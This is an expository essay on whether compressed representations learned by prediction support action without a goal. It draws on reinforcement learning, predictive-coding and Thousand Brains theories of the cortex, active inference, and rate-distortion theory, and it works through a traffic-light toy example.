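# Whether compressed representations learned by prediction are useful for action without a goal

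## The question and the notions it rests on

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a system turns raw input, such as camera images, into an internal code that it can work from. One way to learn such a code is to predict: the system watches a stream of input and learns to guess what comes next. Take a self-driving car that has learned its code from video in this way and now comes up to a traffic light. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a light 20 pixels wide and 20 high covers about one pixel in 5,000, and the moment when it will change may be hard to guess from inside the car. A system can predict nearly all of the video well and ignore the light. Yet the car could not drive safely with a code that lacked the light's colour, as Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for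 Control?*

The question is whether learning to predict sensory input produces a compressed representation that is useful for action, or whether something must first mark what matters. The same question arises in neuroscience, where some theories describe the cerebral cortex as a predictor. It matters to engineers because a system can learn to predict without labels or rewards made by hand, since each recorded frame provides the correct answer for a prediction from earlier frames. *Understanding the World Through Action* (Levine, 2021) identifies the human effort of producing labels and rewards as often the main bottleneck in training large systems.

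### From observation to representation

An observation is what the system senses at one moment, here a single camera frame. The state is the set of facts about the world that, together with the action taken, determine what can happen next. Here it includes the colour of the light, the car's speed and the pedestrian behind a parked van. One frame shows the light but not the car's speed or the pedestrian, so a system that acts only on the latest observation will sometimes act badly.

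Ideally, the system would keep a belief state in memory. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a probability for each possible state of the world, given everything the system has observed and done so far. If a pedestrian walked behind the van two seconds ago, the belief state gives a high probability to her still being there, although no pixel shows her. With a correct model of the world, the system could update these probabilities by Bayes' rule at every new observation, and they would contain all the information it needs to act optimally. This computation is infeasible for anything as large as a street, so practical systems learn a substitute.

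The encoder turns an observation, or a history of observations, into a representation, such as a list of 100 numbers in place of two million pixels. This compression is lossy, meaning that the encoder discards part of the input. Rakelly and colleagues say that a representation "aliases" two different states when it gives them the same code. Anything that acts on the representation alone then has to treat those states alike.

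### Acting for reward

Reinforcement learning models the problem of choosing actions as a Markov decision process. This process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

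A toy example of a car crossing at a traffic light has all of these parts. At every step the light is red or green with equal probability, whatever it showed before. The four states are waiting at red, waiting at green, across on red and across on green, and the two actions are wait and go. Getting across on green gives a reward of 1, getting across on red gives −10, and waiting gives 0. The episode ends once the car is across.

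A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, such as "go on green, wait on red". The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a car that waits two steps and then crosses on green for a reward of 1 earns a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

The optimal action value, Q*, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. Going is worth 1 at green and −10 at red. Waiting has the same value, x, at either colour. Half the time the light is green at the next step, and the car goes and receives 1. The other half of the time it is red, and the car waits again, which is worth x. So x = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × x), which gives x = 9/11, or about 0.82. The best policy picks the action with the higher Q* in each state, so the car goes at green (1 against 0.82) and waits at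 red (0.82 against −10). The expected return for a car that arrives at a random moment is about 0.91.

If the encoder represents the two colours identically, going earns 1 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −4.5. The car's best policy is then never to move, which reduces its return from 0.91 to 0.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is, in bits. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the values that X can take. The light at the toy crossing has an entropy of 1 bit. A light that was green nine times out of ten would have an entropy of 0.47 bits, since you could usually guess its colour without looking.

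Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Rakelly and colleagues write it as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once one knows Y. At the toy crossing, the colour of the light and the car's best action share 1 bit, because the colour determines the best action. The colour now and the colour at the next step share 0 bits, so knowing the current colour doesn't help predict the next one.

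Whether a predictor would drop the light's colour depends largely on what it has to predict and whether it is given the action. If it predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and its data include cars that drove off at red, the colour determines whether the car ends up having crossed on green or on red. Training on prediction would then favour keeping the colour.

### Learning signals and goal structure

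Textbooks sort machine learning by the signal the learner gets. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as the label "brake" that a human driver has given to a video frame. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reward that indicates how good its action was but not which action would have been best, so it has to try different actions. Unsupervised learning has neither labels nor rewards. Its predictive form, which researchers often call self-supervised learning, takes the target from the data themselves, such as the next frame of a video or the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, starts its training by predicting the next token.

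A system trained without a reward can still reflect someone's judgment about what matters. Levine observes that people design self-supervised objectives, often with considerable insight into the domain, and that an objective has to correlate meaningfully with later tasks. A wider term than reward is therefore useful. Goal structure is whatever in a system or its training marks some outcomes as more important than others, and it comes in three grades.

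A system may have no goal at all. A network comes close to this if it learns to predict dashboard video with no other task and no preference about what happens on the road.

It may have a general purpose, or a set of possible goals. One such purpose is empowerment, an agent's influence over its environment. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, ask whether an agent that maximises empowerment can learn a representation of only those features that matter for control, with no reward function. Levine proposes that agents learn to reach any outcome that is possible in their world. The policy then takes a goal as a second input beside the state, and a robot with spare time would imagine outcomes and practise bringing them about. He concedes a limit: some rewards do not correspond to reaching any single outcome. (A reward for patrolling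 between two doors would be one, since standing at either door earns nothing.)

Or it may have one specific reward, as at the toy crossing.

Researchers often use "reward-free" for work that belongs to the middle grade. In such work the agent learns without reward, but its designers have built the training to serve later rewards. *TD-JEPA* (2025) starts from a "reward-free Markov decision process", which is the process defined above without the reward. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the usual procedure. In a long first phase, the agent interacts with its environment and receives no reward. In a much shorter second phase, it receives tasks in the form of reward functions and has to solve them with what it has learned. During the first phase the agent can still learn where its behaviours lead. *CrossBFM* (2026) keeps this knowledge separate from how much reward lies there, so that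 one can put in any reward afterwards.

We therefore need to distinguish three similar phrases. "Without reward" means no task provides a number for the agent to accumulate. "Without a goal fixed in advance" means the goal may be given later, perhaps from a known set. "Without any goal" means nothing in the system or its training marks one outcome as better than another. An empowerment agent, for example, learns without reward but has a goal.

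### What "useful" can mean

In the weakest sense, a representation is useful if some rule for choosing actions from its codes does as well as the best rule for choosing actions from the states themselves. A representation that gives red and green the same code fails this test when the two colors call for different actions.

A stronger requirement is that an agent can learn the optimal policy from the representation. Rakelly and colleagues distinguish the two requirements, and a fork in the road illustrates the difference. The left branch leads to a junction with a reward of 10 beyond it, and the right branch leads to a similar junction with a reward of 1 beyond it. At both junctions the best action is to go on green. Suppose the encoder gives both junctions the same code but gives the fork its own. The representation can still express the optimal policy, "turn left, then go on green". But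 Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a value for each action at each code, has only one set of values for both junctions. It therefore values the two branches equally and cannot learn to turn left. A method that scored whole policies by their return might still find the optimal one, so learnability depends on the learning method as well as the code.

In the third sense, a representation is useful if the agent learns the policy faster from it than from raw input. A guarantee that learning will eventually succeed doesn't limit how long it takes. For example, an encoder that shuffled the pixels of every frame by one fixed rule would lose no information, but it would slow down most networks built for images, because they rely on neighbouring pixels being related. Faster learning also doesn't prove that a representation is useful in the other two senses. A code that omits the traffic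 light might let the car learn to keep its lane in a fraction of the usual time but prevent it from ever learning to stop at red lights.

### Three positions

One position is that prediction is enough. To predict well, a system has to compress its input, which requires finding regularities such as objects, speeds and the habits of other drivers, and these are what any action would need. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argued that if you drop the reward and only minimise prediction error, "you still get intelligent systems" that learn powerful abstractions. The belief state lends this view some support, because its definition includes no reward, yet it contains what optimal action requires. But it also assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, relevant or not, which is more than a list of 100 numbers can hold.

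The opposing view, that a goal must shape the code, starts from this limited capacity. An encoder that cannot keep everything needs some measure of what to keep, and on this view prediction error is the wrong one, because it can give more weight to the texture of a cloud than to the colour of a light. Levine holds a version of this view. He argues that AI systems are useful through the decisions they support, so their learning objective should push them towards whatever is most useful for affecting the world. He would base that objective on the middle grade of goal structure rather than on a single reward.

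Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, sounds stricter. In the interview Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and denies that next-token prediction is a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. He is milder about the code itself. He says an agent uses everything it senses to learn a model of what follows from its actions, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model.

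Patel, arguing against him, takes a position in between, in which prediction builds the code and a goal selects from it. He expects language models trained on human text to provide a base for later learning from experience. In the case of the car, training on video would produce the 100 numbers, a few of which happen to track the light, and a modest amount of reward would train the policy to use those few. Prediction would then only have to preserve information about the light, without marking it as important.

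All sides in this dispute need a goal once the system has to act. Without rewards, the toy crossing still has states and probabilities, but it has no Q* and no policy is better than another. The positions differ on whether the goal must be present while the code forms or can be added afterwards. If it is added afterwards, the system can use only the information the encoder has kept. If training on prediction has given red and green the same code, no later reward, however large, will separate them unless the encoder is retrained.

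## The cortex as a learner that predicts

Animals may have an encoder that learns by prediction and supports action well. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Most of it is neocortex, which takes part in perception, planning and, in humans, language. Several theorists hold that the neocortex learns mainly by predicting its own input. If they are right, something must still determine how the animal uses what the neocortex has learned, and the theories differ a good deal on what that is.

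### Redundancy and prediction error

Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, proposed an early, related theory in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be about equally bright, so nerve signals that encoded every point separately would mostly repeat one another. Barlow suggested that the relay stations between the sense organs and the cortex recode the signals to remove this redundancy, so that fewer impulses carry the same information. He also considered a rival idea, that the relays detect "passwords", stimuli with a special significance for the animal. Detecting passwords requires a goal that determines which stimuli matter, while removing redundancy requires only the statistics of the input.

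Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a working model of cortical prediction in *Predictive Coding in the Visual Cortex* (1999). Their network has a stack of levels, as the visual cortex does. The neurons at each level have activities, r, and a set of connection weights, U, turns those activities into a prediction of the activity at the level below. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The prediction, Ur, travels down.
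2. The lower level subtracts it from the actual input, I, and sends only the error, I − Ur, back up.
3. The neurons change their activities to shrink the error, while a prediction from the level above them, r_above, pulls on them as well.
4. Over many images the weights also change, so that later predictions start closer to the input.

In simplified form, the rule for updating the activities is

Δr = k × [Uᵀ(I − Ur)/σ² + (r_above − r)/σ_above²]

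where k sets the size of the step, Uᵀ routes each error back to the neurons whose predictions caused it, and the two variances, σ² and σ_above², express how noisy each source is.

Suppose a neuron predicts that two pixels each have a brightness equal to its own activity. If both pixels have a true brightness of 4 and the neuron's activity starts at 1, each error is 3. With k at 0.25, σ² at 1 and no higher level, the activity rises to 2.5, then 3.25, then 3.625, and approaches 4. If a higher level predicts an activity of 1 and is as reliable as each pixel, the activity settles at 3, where the pixels' upward pull of 2 × (4 − 3) equals the higher level's downward pull of 3 − 1.

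Rao and Ballard trained the network on patches of natural images. Its error neurons then behaved like certain cells in the visual cortex, which respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the part of the image they cover. Long contours are common in natural images, so the higher level could predict the middle of a long bar from its surroundings, which left little error. When Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback from the higher level, the neurons kept responding to long bars. Researchers have since looked for similar error signals in the visual cortex of mice.

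In this model "prediction" means that one level predicts the present activity of the level below, so in machine-learning terms it is closer to reconstruction than to guessing the next observation. It also has no actions. An image arrives, the network settles, and the next image arrives. (Rao has since proposed cortical modules that handle actions as well as sensory states.)

The model's variances, which determine how much weight each prediction error gets, resemble a measure of importance. Later theorists, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, treat attention as the adjustment of these weights. A driver in fog, for example, gives less weight to visual errors and relies more on memory of the road. But the weights track how reliable a signal is, which is different from how much depends on it. A brake light glimpsed through fog is an unreliable signal, even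 though the driver's safety may depend on it.

### Behaviour as prediction

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld-computer firm Palm, extended prediction to the whole neocortex in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. In his memory-prediction framework, the cortex stores sequences of patterns. When the beginning of a stored sequence appears, the cortex recalls the rest as its prediction. *Chapter 5*, Montana State University's lecture notes on the book's central chapter, lists his main claims: to understand something is to use memory to predict it, and prediction is the primary function of the neocortex.

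Hawkins also argued that behaviour is a kind of prediction. Before you reach for a cup, your cortex predicts the sensations of the reaching arm. As this prediction passes down the hierarchy, it becomes commands to the muscles, and the movement makes the prediction come true. The notes suggest tentatively that the large front part of the human cortex directs behaviour to satisfy its predictions.

This explains how prediction can cause movement, but not why one movement occurs rather than another. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, points out that "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" are both self-fulfilling predictions once they are connected to the arm. Either one ends with no error, so a learner that only discards false predictions has no basis for choosing between them. At the toy crossing, a car that predicts it will go at red and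 then goes has predicted as well as one that predicts it will wait and then waits. Byrnes concludes that reward has to select between such predictions. He applies the same argument to thinking, since "I will break this problem into parts" is also a prediction that a mind can make true, and only the results show whether it was a good idea.

### The Thousand Brains theory and its software

Movement enters much earlier in Hawkins's later work. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes the neocortex as a large number of cortical columns, each 300 to 600 micrometres across and each a complete system for sensing and moving. Suppose a column receives input from one fingertip. As the finger moves over a mug, one group of cells uses information about the movement to track where the fingertip is on the mug. Another group registers what the finger feels, such as a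 rim or a curve, and the connections between the two groups store which feature belongs at which location. A third group represents the mug as a whole, and its activity stays stable while the finger moves.

The column can therefore predict what the finger will feel after a given movement, so its predictions are conditioned on action. A column that learned only a fixed sequence of touches would fail as soon as the finger took another route.

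Hawkins and colleagues also note that, as far as anyone knows, every column sends some output to the brain's movement systems. Columns in visual regions, for example, connect to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that generates eye movements. Branches of the same fibres carry a copy of the command through the thalamus to the next cortical region. Hawkins and colleagues call the cortex's connections to the striatum, where reward signals influence learning, "undoubtedly important" but leave them outside their paper's scope. The 2025 theory therefore gives every column a means of acting but leaves out one of the main routes by which an animal's interests could direct that action.

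The Thousand Brains Project, which Hawkins started, is implementing the theory in open-source software called Monty. Each "learning module" in Monty represents a column and contains a goal-state generator, which can propose a desired state of the world or of a sensor. In a forum reply, *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, the project says it put a generator in every module because it expects planning to occur throughout the cortex rather than in one special region. The reply calls the link between this generator and a particular cortical layer speculative.

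So far the goals are modest. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the project's white paper, describes a policy for testing hypotheses, in which the generator chooses sensor movements that help tell one candidate object from another. If a module cannot tell whether it is touching a mug or a tin, for example, it can propose feeling for a handle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tests Monty on recognising objects and their orientation, with movement policies that speed up recognition, and leaves unsupervised learning for later work. The engineers have in effect given the system one general goal, to identify what it is sensing, but that goal would not tell a robot what to do with the mug.

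The Thousand Brains Project is still planning how its system would pursue goals that involve changing the world. Its *Decompose Goals into Subgoals & Communicate* gives the example of setting a dinner table, which no single module could do alone. A module that models dinner tables would receive the goal "set for eating", detect that the fork is out of place and pass a subgoal to the module that models forks. That module would then send a goal to the motor system or to a module that controls a hand. The team has not yet worked out how the software would learn which changes in a fork bring about which changes in a table, and an early version might assume a ready-made routine for moving objects. In May 2026, the project's *Motor System Improvements* still listed splitting goals, interpreting goal states in the motor system and learning policies by reinforcement as work to be done.

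In the dinner-table plan, the table module receives its goal from elsewhere. The white paper traces the goal at the top of such a chain to an "innate requirement" and leaves reinforcement learning to future versions. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* says that the system learns its models of the world "in an unsupervised manner, without reward signals", but that something like reinforcement learning may later train the parts that correspond to regions below the cortex.

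### One algorithm for the whole sheet

Hawkins bases his confidence in a single cortical principle on the work of Vernon Mountcastle, the American neurophysiologist who discovered cortical columns in the 1950s. Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit, and that a region becomes visual or auditory because of its connections. If so, one theory could explain vision, touch and language. The hypothesis also limits where goals could come from, because a circuit that learns to see in one place and to parse sentences in another cannot have the aims of either task built in.

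Part of the evidence is anatomical. The same layers appear across the cortex, with similar cell types and connections. Hawkins adds that the human neocortex expanded within a few million years, long enough for evolution to make more copies of a circuit but probably too short to produce many new ones. People also learn skills, such as programming, for which no circuit can have evolved.

Rewiring experiments are more direct. In *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway* (2000), Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur studied ferrets in which surgeons had redirected fibres from the eye into the auditory pathway of one hemisphere soon after birth. The researchers rewarded the animals for responding one way to lights and another to sounds. When they showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could detect, the ferrets gave the response they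 had learned for lights. The auditory cortex had formed a code for visual input that the rest of the brain could act on, although the animals saw less sharply with it than with a normal visual cortex.

The main objection is that circuits can look alike and still compute different things. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argue in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) that the cortex more plausibly contains a varied set of elementary operations, which different regions combine in different ways. The anatomy also varies between regions. The primary visual cortex of primates has far more neurons under each square millimetre than most regions do, and the layer that receives most sensory input is thin in the motor cortex. Byrnes, who largely accepts uniformity, allows that genes may set the wiring between regions and tune the learning rule region by region. Genes that control which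 signals reach a region, and how fast it learns from them, can favour some content over other content without any reward.

### Dividing the work between brain regions

Even if the cortex is uniform, it is only one part of the brain. In *What Are the Computations of the Cerebellum, the Basal Ganglia and the Cerebral Cortex?* (1999), the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya sorted the brain's large structures by the learning signal each receives. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, receives detailed error signals through fibres from the brainstem, which suits supervised learning. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, receive reward signals through dopamine, which suits reinforcement learning. Doya assigned the cortex unsupervised learning, driven by the statistics of its input.

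If the three brain regions controlled the car at the crossing together, the cortex would represent the light as red, the cerebellum would predict where the car would end up if it went, and the basal ganglia would assign that outcome a low value.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that the basal ganglia learn from reward. The firing of dopamine cells in the midbrain tracks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, which Q-learning also uses to correct its values. These cells send dense connections to the striatum, where dopamine changes the strength of synapses. It is less certain that the cortex learns without reward, because dopamine fibres also reach the frontal cortex, and acetylcholine released in sensory areas could steer the cortex towards features that matter for the current task.

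Hawkins similarly distinguishes a "new brain", the neocortex, from an "old brain", which is everything else. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he compares the neocortex to a map, which can show how to get somewhere but doesn't supply a reason to go there. He describes a hungry animal whose neocortex finds two routes to food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex presents both neutrally. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that stop the animal from crossing the field. Neuroscientists object to the labels because birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and the "old" regions have also kept evolving. But Hawkins's claim about what each part does doesn't depend on which came first.

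Byrnes divides the brain differently, into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is useless at birth and acquires all its knowledge through learning. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, part of the basal ganglia and much of the cerebellum. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose innate circuits produce hunger, fear and social drives and send reward signals to the learning subsystem.

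He agrees with Hawkins that a model of the world has no motives of its own, but objects that Hawkins never explains how the old brain interprets patterns in the cortex. In the tiger story, the old brain somehow recognises that a pattern of cortical activity stands for a tiger. But the cortex learned that pattern itself, so genes could not have specified the code in advance. The problem is worse for abstract concepts such as popularity. The neocortex can represent whether you are popular but, on Hawkins's account, attaches no value to it, and the circuits that assign value are too simple to represent popularity.

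Byrnes's partial answer is that the brain memorises which cortical patterns have led to good or bad results, without understanding what the patterns mean, and passes value back from ends to the means of achieving them. For example, an engineer who wants a machine to work comes to want a gear for it, and then a lubricant for the gear. This explains how value spreads, but the first values still have to come from innate circuits, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how those circuits would specify a complicated aim.

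His view of the code itself also differs from Doya's. He suspects that an innate detector for speech sounds signals to an infant's cortex that these sounds are worth modelling. In his account, the cortex's models also grow stronger or weaker depending on reward as well as on how well they predict, so the goal already influences the code as it forms.

### Slow features and a simulated water maze

Legenstein, Wilbert and Wiskott (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams*, built a small version of the strict division, with one network that learns from images without reward and a second, on top of it, that learns from reward. They adapted the task from a standard experiment in which a rat swims in milky water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. In the simulation, a fish swims in a square tank, and the system receives a 155-by-155-pixel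 image of the tank from above that shows the fish but not the target.

The encoder uses slow feature analysis. The idea is that raw pixels flicker from moment to moment, while the facts behind them, such as where an object is, usually change gradually. The method looks for functions of the image, y₁, y₂ and so on, whose values change as little as possible over time. In symbols, it minimises

Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨(dyⱼ/dt)²⟩

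where the angle brackets denote an average over time. Each feature must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out the useless solution of a constant, and must be uncorrelated with the others, so that each one codes for something different. Slowness amounts to a very simple kind of prediction: the best features are those for which "the same as a moment ago" is an accurate forecast.

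In the first phase, the fish drifted at random while a four-layer network learned its slow features from up to 200,000 images per layer. In the second phase, Legenstein and colleagues kept the 16 slowest features and trained a small Q-learning network on them. This network received a positive reward when the fish reached the target, a negative one when it hit a wall, and none otherwise. Within about 40 episodes, it learned a near-optimal route from anywhere in the tank, a learning speed comparable to that of rats.

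A harder task added two kinds of fish, one that had to reach a cross and one that had to reach a disk. The positions of the cross and disk changed in every episode. The controller had to set both speed and turning, and it received a reward for each step that brought the fish closer to its target. With the 32 slowest features, it learned about as well as a controller that received the exact positions, angle and type of fish as numbers. With only 16 features, it learned more slowly and received less reward. With 64, it received as much reward as with 32 but sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

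Legenstein and colleagues then replaced slow feature analysis with principal component analysis, a common compression method that keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most. The controller hardly learned the task, even with 64 features. In a related test that applied the method to whole images, a linear readout could recover the type of fish but not the positions of the fish or the targets. The positions may have been lost, or they may have been encoded in a form the controller could not use. The two encoders both learned without reward but differed greatly in how useful they were for action, so the choice of training objective can matter as much as the presence of a reward.

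It is less clear that the result supports learning without any goal. The training images contained only the fish, the cross and the disk, and in the water-maze version only the fish, so nearly everything that could vary slowly was something the task required. A cloud drifting in the background would also have varied slowly, and the encoder might have used some of its 16 features for the cloud instead of the fish. Legenstein and colleagues also trained a separate encoder for each task, on images made for that task.

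An encoder that keeps the slowest features would discard the colour of the traffic light at the toy crossing long before it discarded the type of fish in the harder task, however much reward depended on the colour. If both are coded as +1 and −1, each switch is a squared change of 4. The type of fish switched with a probability of 0.002 at each step, so its average squared change is 0.002 × 4 = 0.008 per step. The light changes colour half the time, so its average is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

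### Active inference

All the proposals so far either leave the goal out or obtain it from outside the predictor. Friston's free-energy principle is an attempt to do without that outside source. It starts from a quantity called variational free energy:

F = E_q[log₂ q(s) − log₂ p(o, s)] = D_KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − log₂ p(o)

Here o is an observation, s is a possible state of the world, p is the organism's model of how states and observations go together, and q(s) is its current belief about the state. E_q is an average over that belief. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when the two are the same. The last term, −log₂ p(o), is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the model gave it a low probability.

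An organism can lower F in two ways. It can revise its belief until q(s) matches p(s|o), which is perception, or it can act to receive observations that are probable under its model, which Friston calls active inference. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until the sensations match. This account details a mechanism that Hawkins had only outlined.

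To choose between plans, the agent has to compare futures it has not yet observed. For this, active inference uses the expected free energy of a plan π, which for a single future step is

G(π) = −E[D_KL(q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π))] − E[log₂ p(o|C)]

Both averages are taken over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan, and the agent favours plans with a low G. The first term lowers G more the more an observation is likely to change the agent's belief about the state, so the agent favours informative plans. The second term raises G when observations have a low probability under p(o|C), where C stands for the agent's prior preferences.

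The toy crossing shows what each term contributes. Suppose the car can see the light, so there is nothing to learn, and p(o|C) assigns a probability of 0.9 to being across on green, 0.09 to waiting and 0.01 to being across on red. The penalties are then 0.15, 3.47 and 6.64 bits. The car chooses the smaller penalty, so it goes at green (0.15 against 3.47) and waits at red (3.47 against 6.64), just as it did when it had a reward.

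If p(o|C) is the same for all three outcomes, each has a surprisal of 1.58 bits and the car has no reason to prefer any action. If the car instead learns p(o|C) from past recordings, as a pure predictor would, it might find that it was waiting 90% of the time, across on green 9% and across on red 1%. Waiting then has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and crossing on green has 3.47, so the car never moves. The car's preferred behaviour depends entirely on the values in p(o|C), and the frequencies in the data are the wrong values to use.

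If a lorry hides the light, creeping forward to see it yields 1 bit, so the information term would lead even a car with flat preferences to look. After looking, it would still have no reason to cross. This kind of curiosity is a general purpose, like empowerment, and it might well produce a code that later goals could use. But minimising prediction error doesn't automatically lead to curiosity. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley show in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that the most natural extension of F into the future discourages exploration. Researchers who use G have added the preference for information by choosing a different formula.

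### The dark room

The best-known objection to deriving goals from prediction is the dark room. It has four steps:

1. Organisms act only to minimise the surprise of their sensory input in the long run.
2. A dark, silent, unchanging room provides input that an organism can predict almost perfectly.
3. Organisms can find such rooms and stay in them.
4. So organisms should seek out dark rooms and stay there until they die.

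Animals rest in burrows, but they come out to eat, so at least one of the premises is false. The critics reject the first, arguing that organisms want things other than predictability.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Clark reject the second in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). Surprise is relative to a model, and a human being's model differs from a stone's. Evolution has produced animals that expect to be fed, warm and on the move. Such an animal finds the room predictable for an hour or so, but then it gets hungry, which its model treats as very improbable. Signals from its body are part of its sensory input, so it can reduce its surprise only by leaving to find food.

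This reply accounts for the behaviour, but the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that an "expectation" of being fed, which an animal keeps however hungry it is, plays the role that everyone else assigns to a desire. If a theorist may posit whatever expectation fits the behaviour, then prediction can accommodate anything an animal does and explains none of it. The philosopher Colin Klein had made a similar case against predictive accounts of motivation in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018). The Thousand Brains Project's criticism is milder. It finds the free-energy principle broadly compatible with its own theory but "often too broad for building practical, intelligent systems".

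Defenders of active inference answered Sun and Firestone in two ways. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), accept that organisms have optimistic expectations about themselves, and argue that treating these expectations as predictions explains how they work together with perception. Anil Seth and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), rely more on the information term, which leads an agent to leave a room where it has nothing left to learn.

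The first answer may be right that brains represent desires and forecasts in the same format, but the two respond differently to contrary evidence. Someone who has gone hungry every day for a month should forecast hunger tomorrow. Their "expectation" of being fed has to withstand that evidence, or they would stop looking for food. In the formula, it does, because p(o|C) is separate from the model that forecasts what will happen. Setting p(o|C) proportional to 2 raised to the power of the reward also turns any reward that depends on the observation into such an expectation. The second term of G then ranks plans for that step exactly as the expected reward would.

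Sun and Firestone are therefore right on the point that matters for learning without a goal. An expectation of this sort is an inborn preference, which the animal did not get by compressing its sensory input. For example, a newborn mammal searches for a nipple before it has tasted milk.

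## Why lossy compression needs a measure of what matters

The two encoders in the fish-tank experiments used different rules for what to discard, and the controller could learn from only one encoder's code. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out a general form for such rules.

### Rate and distortion

Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, starts from a table of costs. The entry d(x, z) is the cost, or distortion, of ending up with z when the input was x. Rate-distortion theory then gives the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below a bound D:

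R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all encoders p(z|x) with an average d(x, z) of at most D

X is the input, Z is the code, and p(z|x) is the probability that the encoder turns x into z. The result can be a fraction of a bit per input because an encoder can encode many inputs together.

The light at the toy crossing is red or green with equal probability. If every mistake about the colour counts as 1, D is the share of mistakes the designer will tolerate. The formula becomes R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A perfect record of the colours takes 1 bit per step. A record that is wrong 10% of the time takes 0.531 bits, and one that is wrong half the time takes none, because guessing is wrong equally often.

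But some mistakes at the crossing are worse than others. If the car mistakes red for green, it goes and gets −10 instead of the 0.82 that waiting was worth, a loss of 10.82. If it mistakes green for red, it waits and loses only 0.18. The first loss is about 60 times the second. That ratio comes from Q*, and therefore from the reward, so no amount of data on how often the light changes would reveal it.

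The distortion function also determines which features the encoder keeps. Suppose it has one bit to spend on a frame that contains the light, which covers 400 pixels, and a cloud of 10,000 pixels that is white or grey with equal probability. If distortion is the number of wrong pixels, the encoder should keep the cloud, because it then gets 200 pixels wrong on average, compared with 5,000 if it keeps the light. If distortion is lost return, it should keep the light, because that reduces the loss by 0.91 and keeping the cloud doesn't reduce it at all.

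Shannon's theorem holds for either distortion function and gives no reason to prefer one. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that the distortion function determines the relevant features but "is not part of the theory", so choosing the function arbitrarily means choosing the features arbitrarily. Engineers often use squared error. Cover and Thomas, in *Rate Distortion Theory*, attribute its popularity to its simplicity and its connection with least-squares prediction. These are good mathematical reasons, but they have little to do with what a car needs to detect.

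Biologists who use the theory usually define the distortion function by what matters to the organism. In *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs*, a 2016 model of sensing, distortion is the food energy that an organism fails to take in. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) treats distortion as the harm that results from confusing one thing with another. An animal should not mistake a tiger for a bush, but it can save memory by using one representation for tigers and lions. The harm from an error can also change from hour to hour. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, note that when an organism needs several nutrients that cannot replace one another, the value of sensing each nutrient depends on the organism's current state.

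### The information bottleneck

Often nobody can write the distortion function down. Tishby and colleagues give the example of speech. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so a great deal of compression is possible without losing a word, but no one has a formula for which changes in the wave matter to a listener. What people do have is recordings paired with transcripts. The information bottleneck uses such a second variable, Y, to determine what the code should keep. The encoder minimises

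I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the code keeps about the input, and the second is the number it keeps about Y. β sets how much the second counts relative to the first. At β = 0 every input gets the same code, and as β grows the code becomes more detailed.

Tishby and colleagues derived a distortion function by solving this problem, rather than choosing one in advance. It is D_KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)), the divergence between the distribution of Y given the input and the distribution of Y given the code. Two inputs that imply the same probabilities for Y can therefore share a code without any loss of information about Y.

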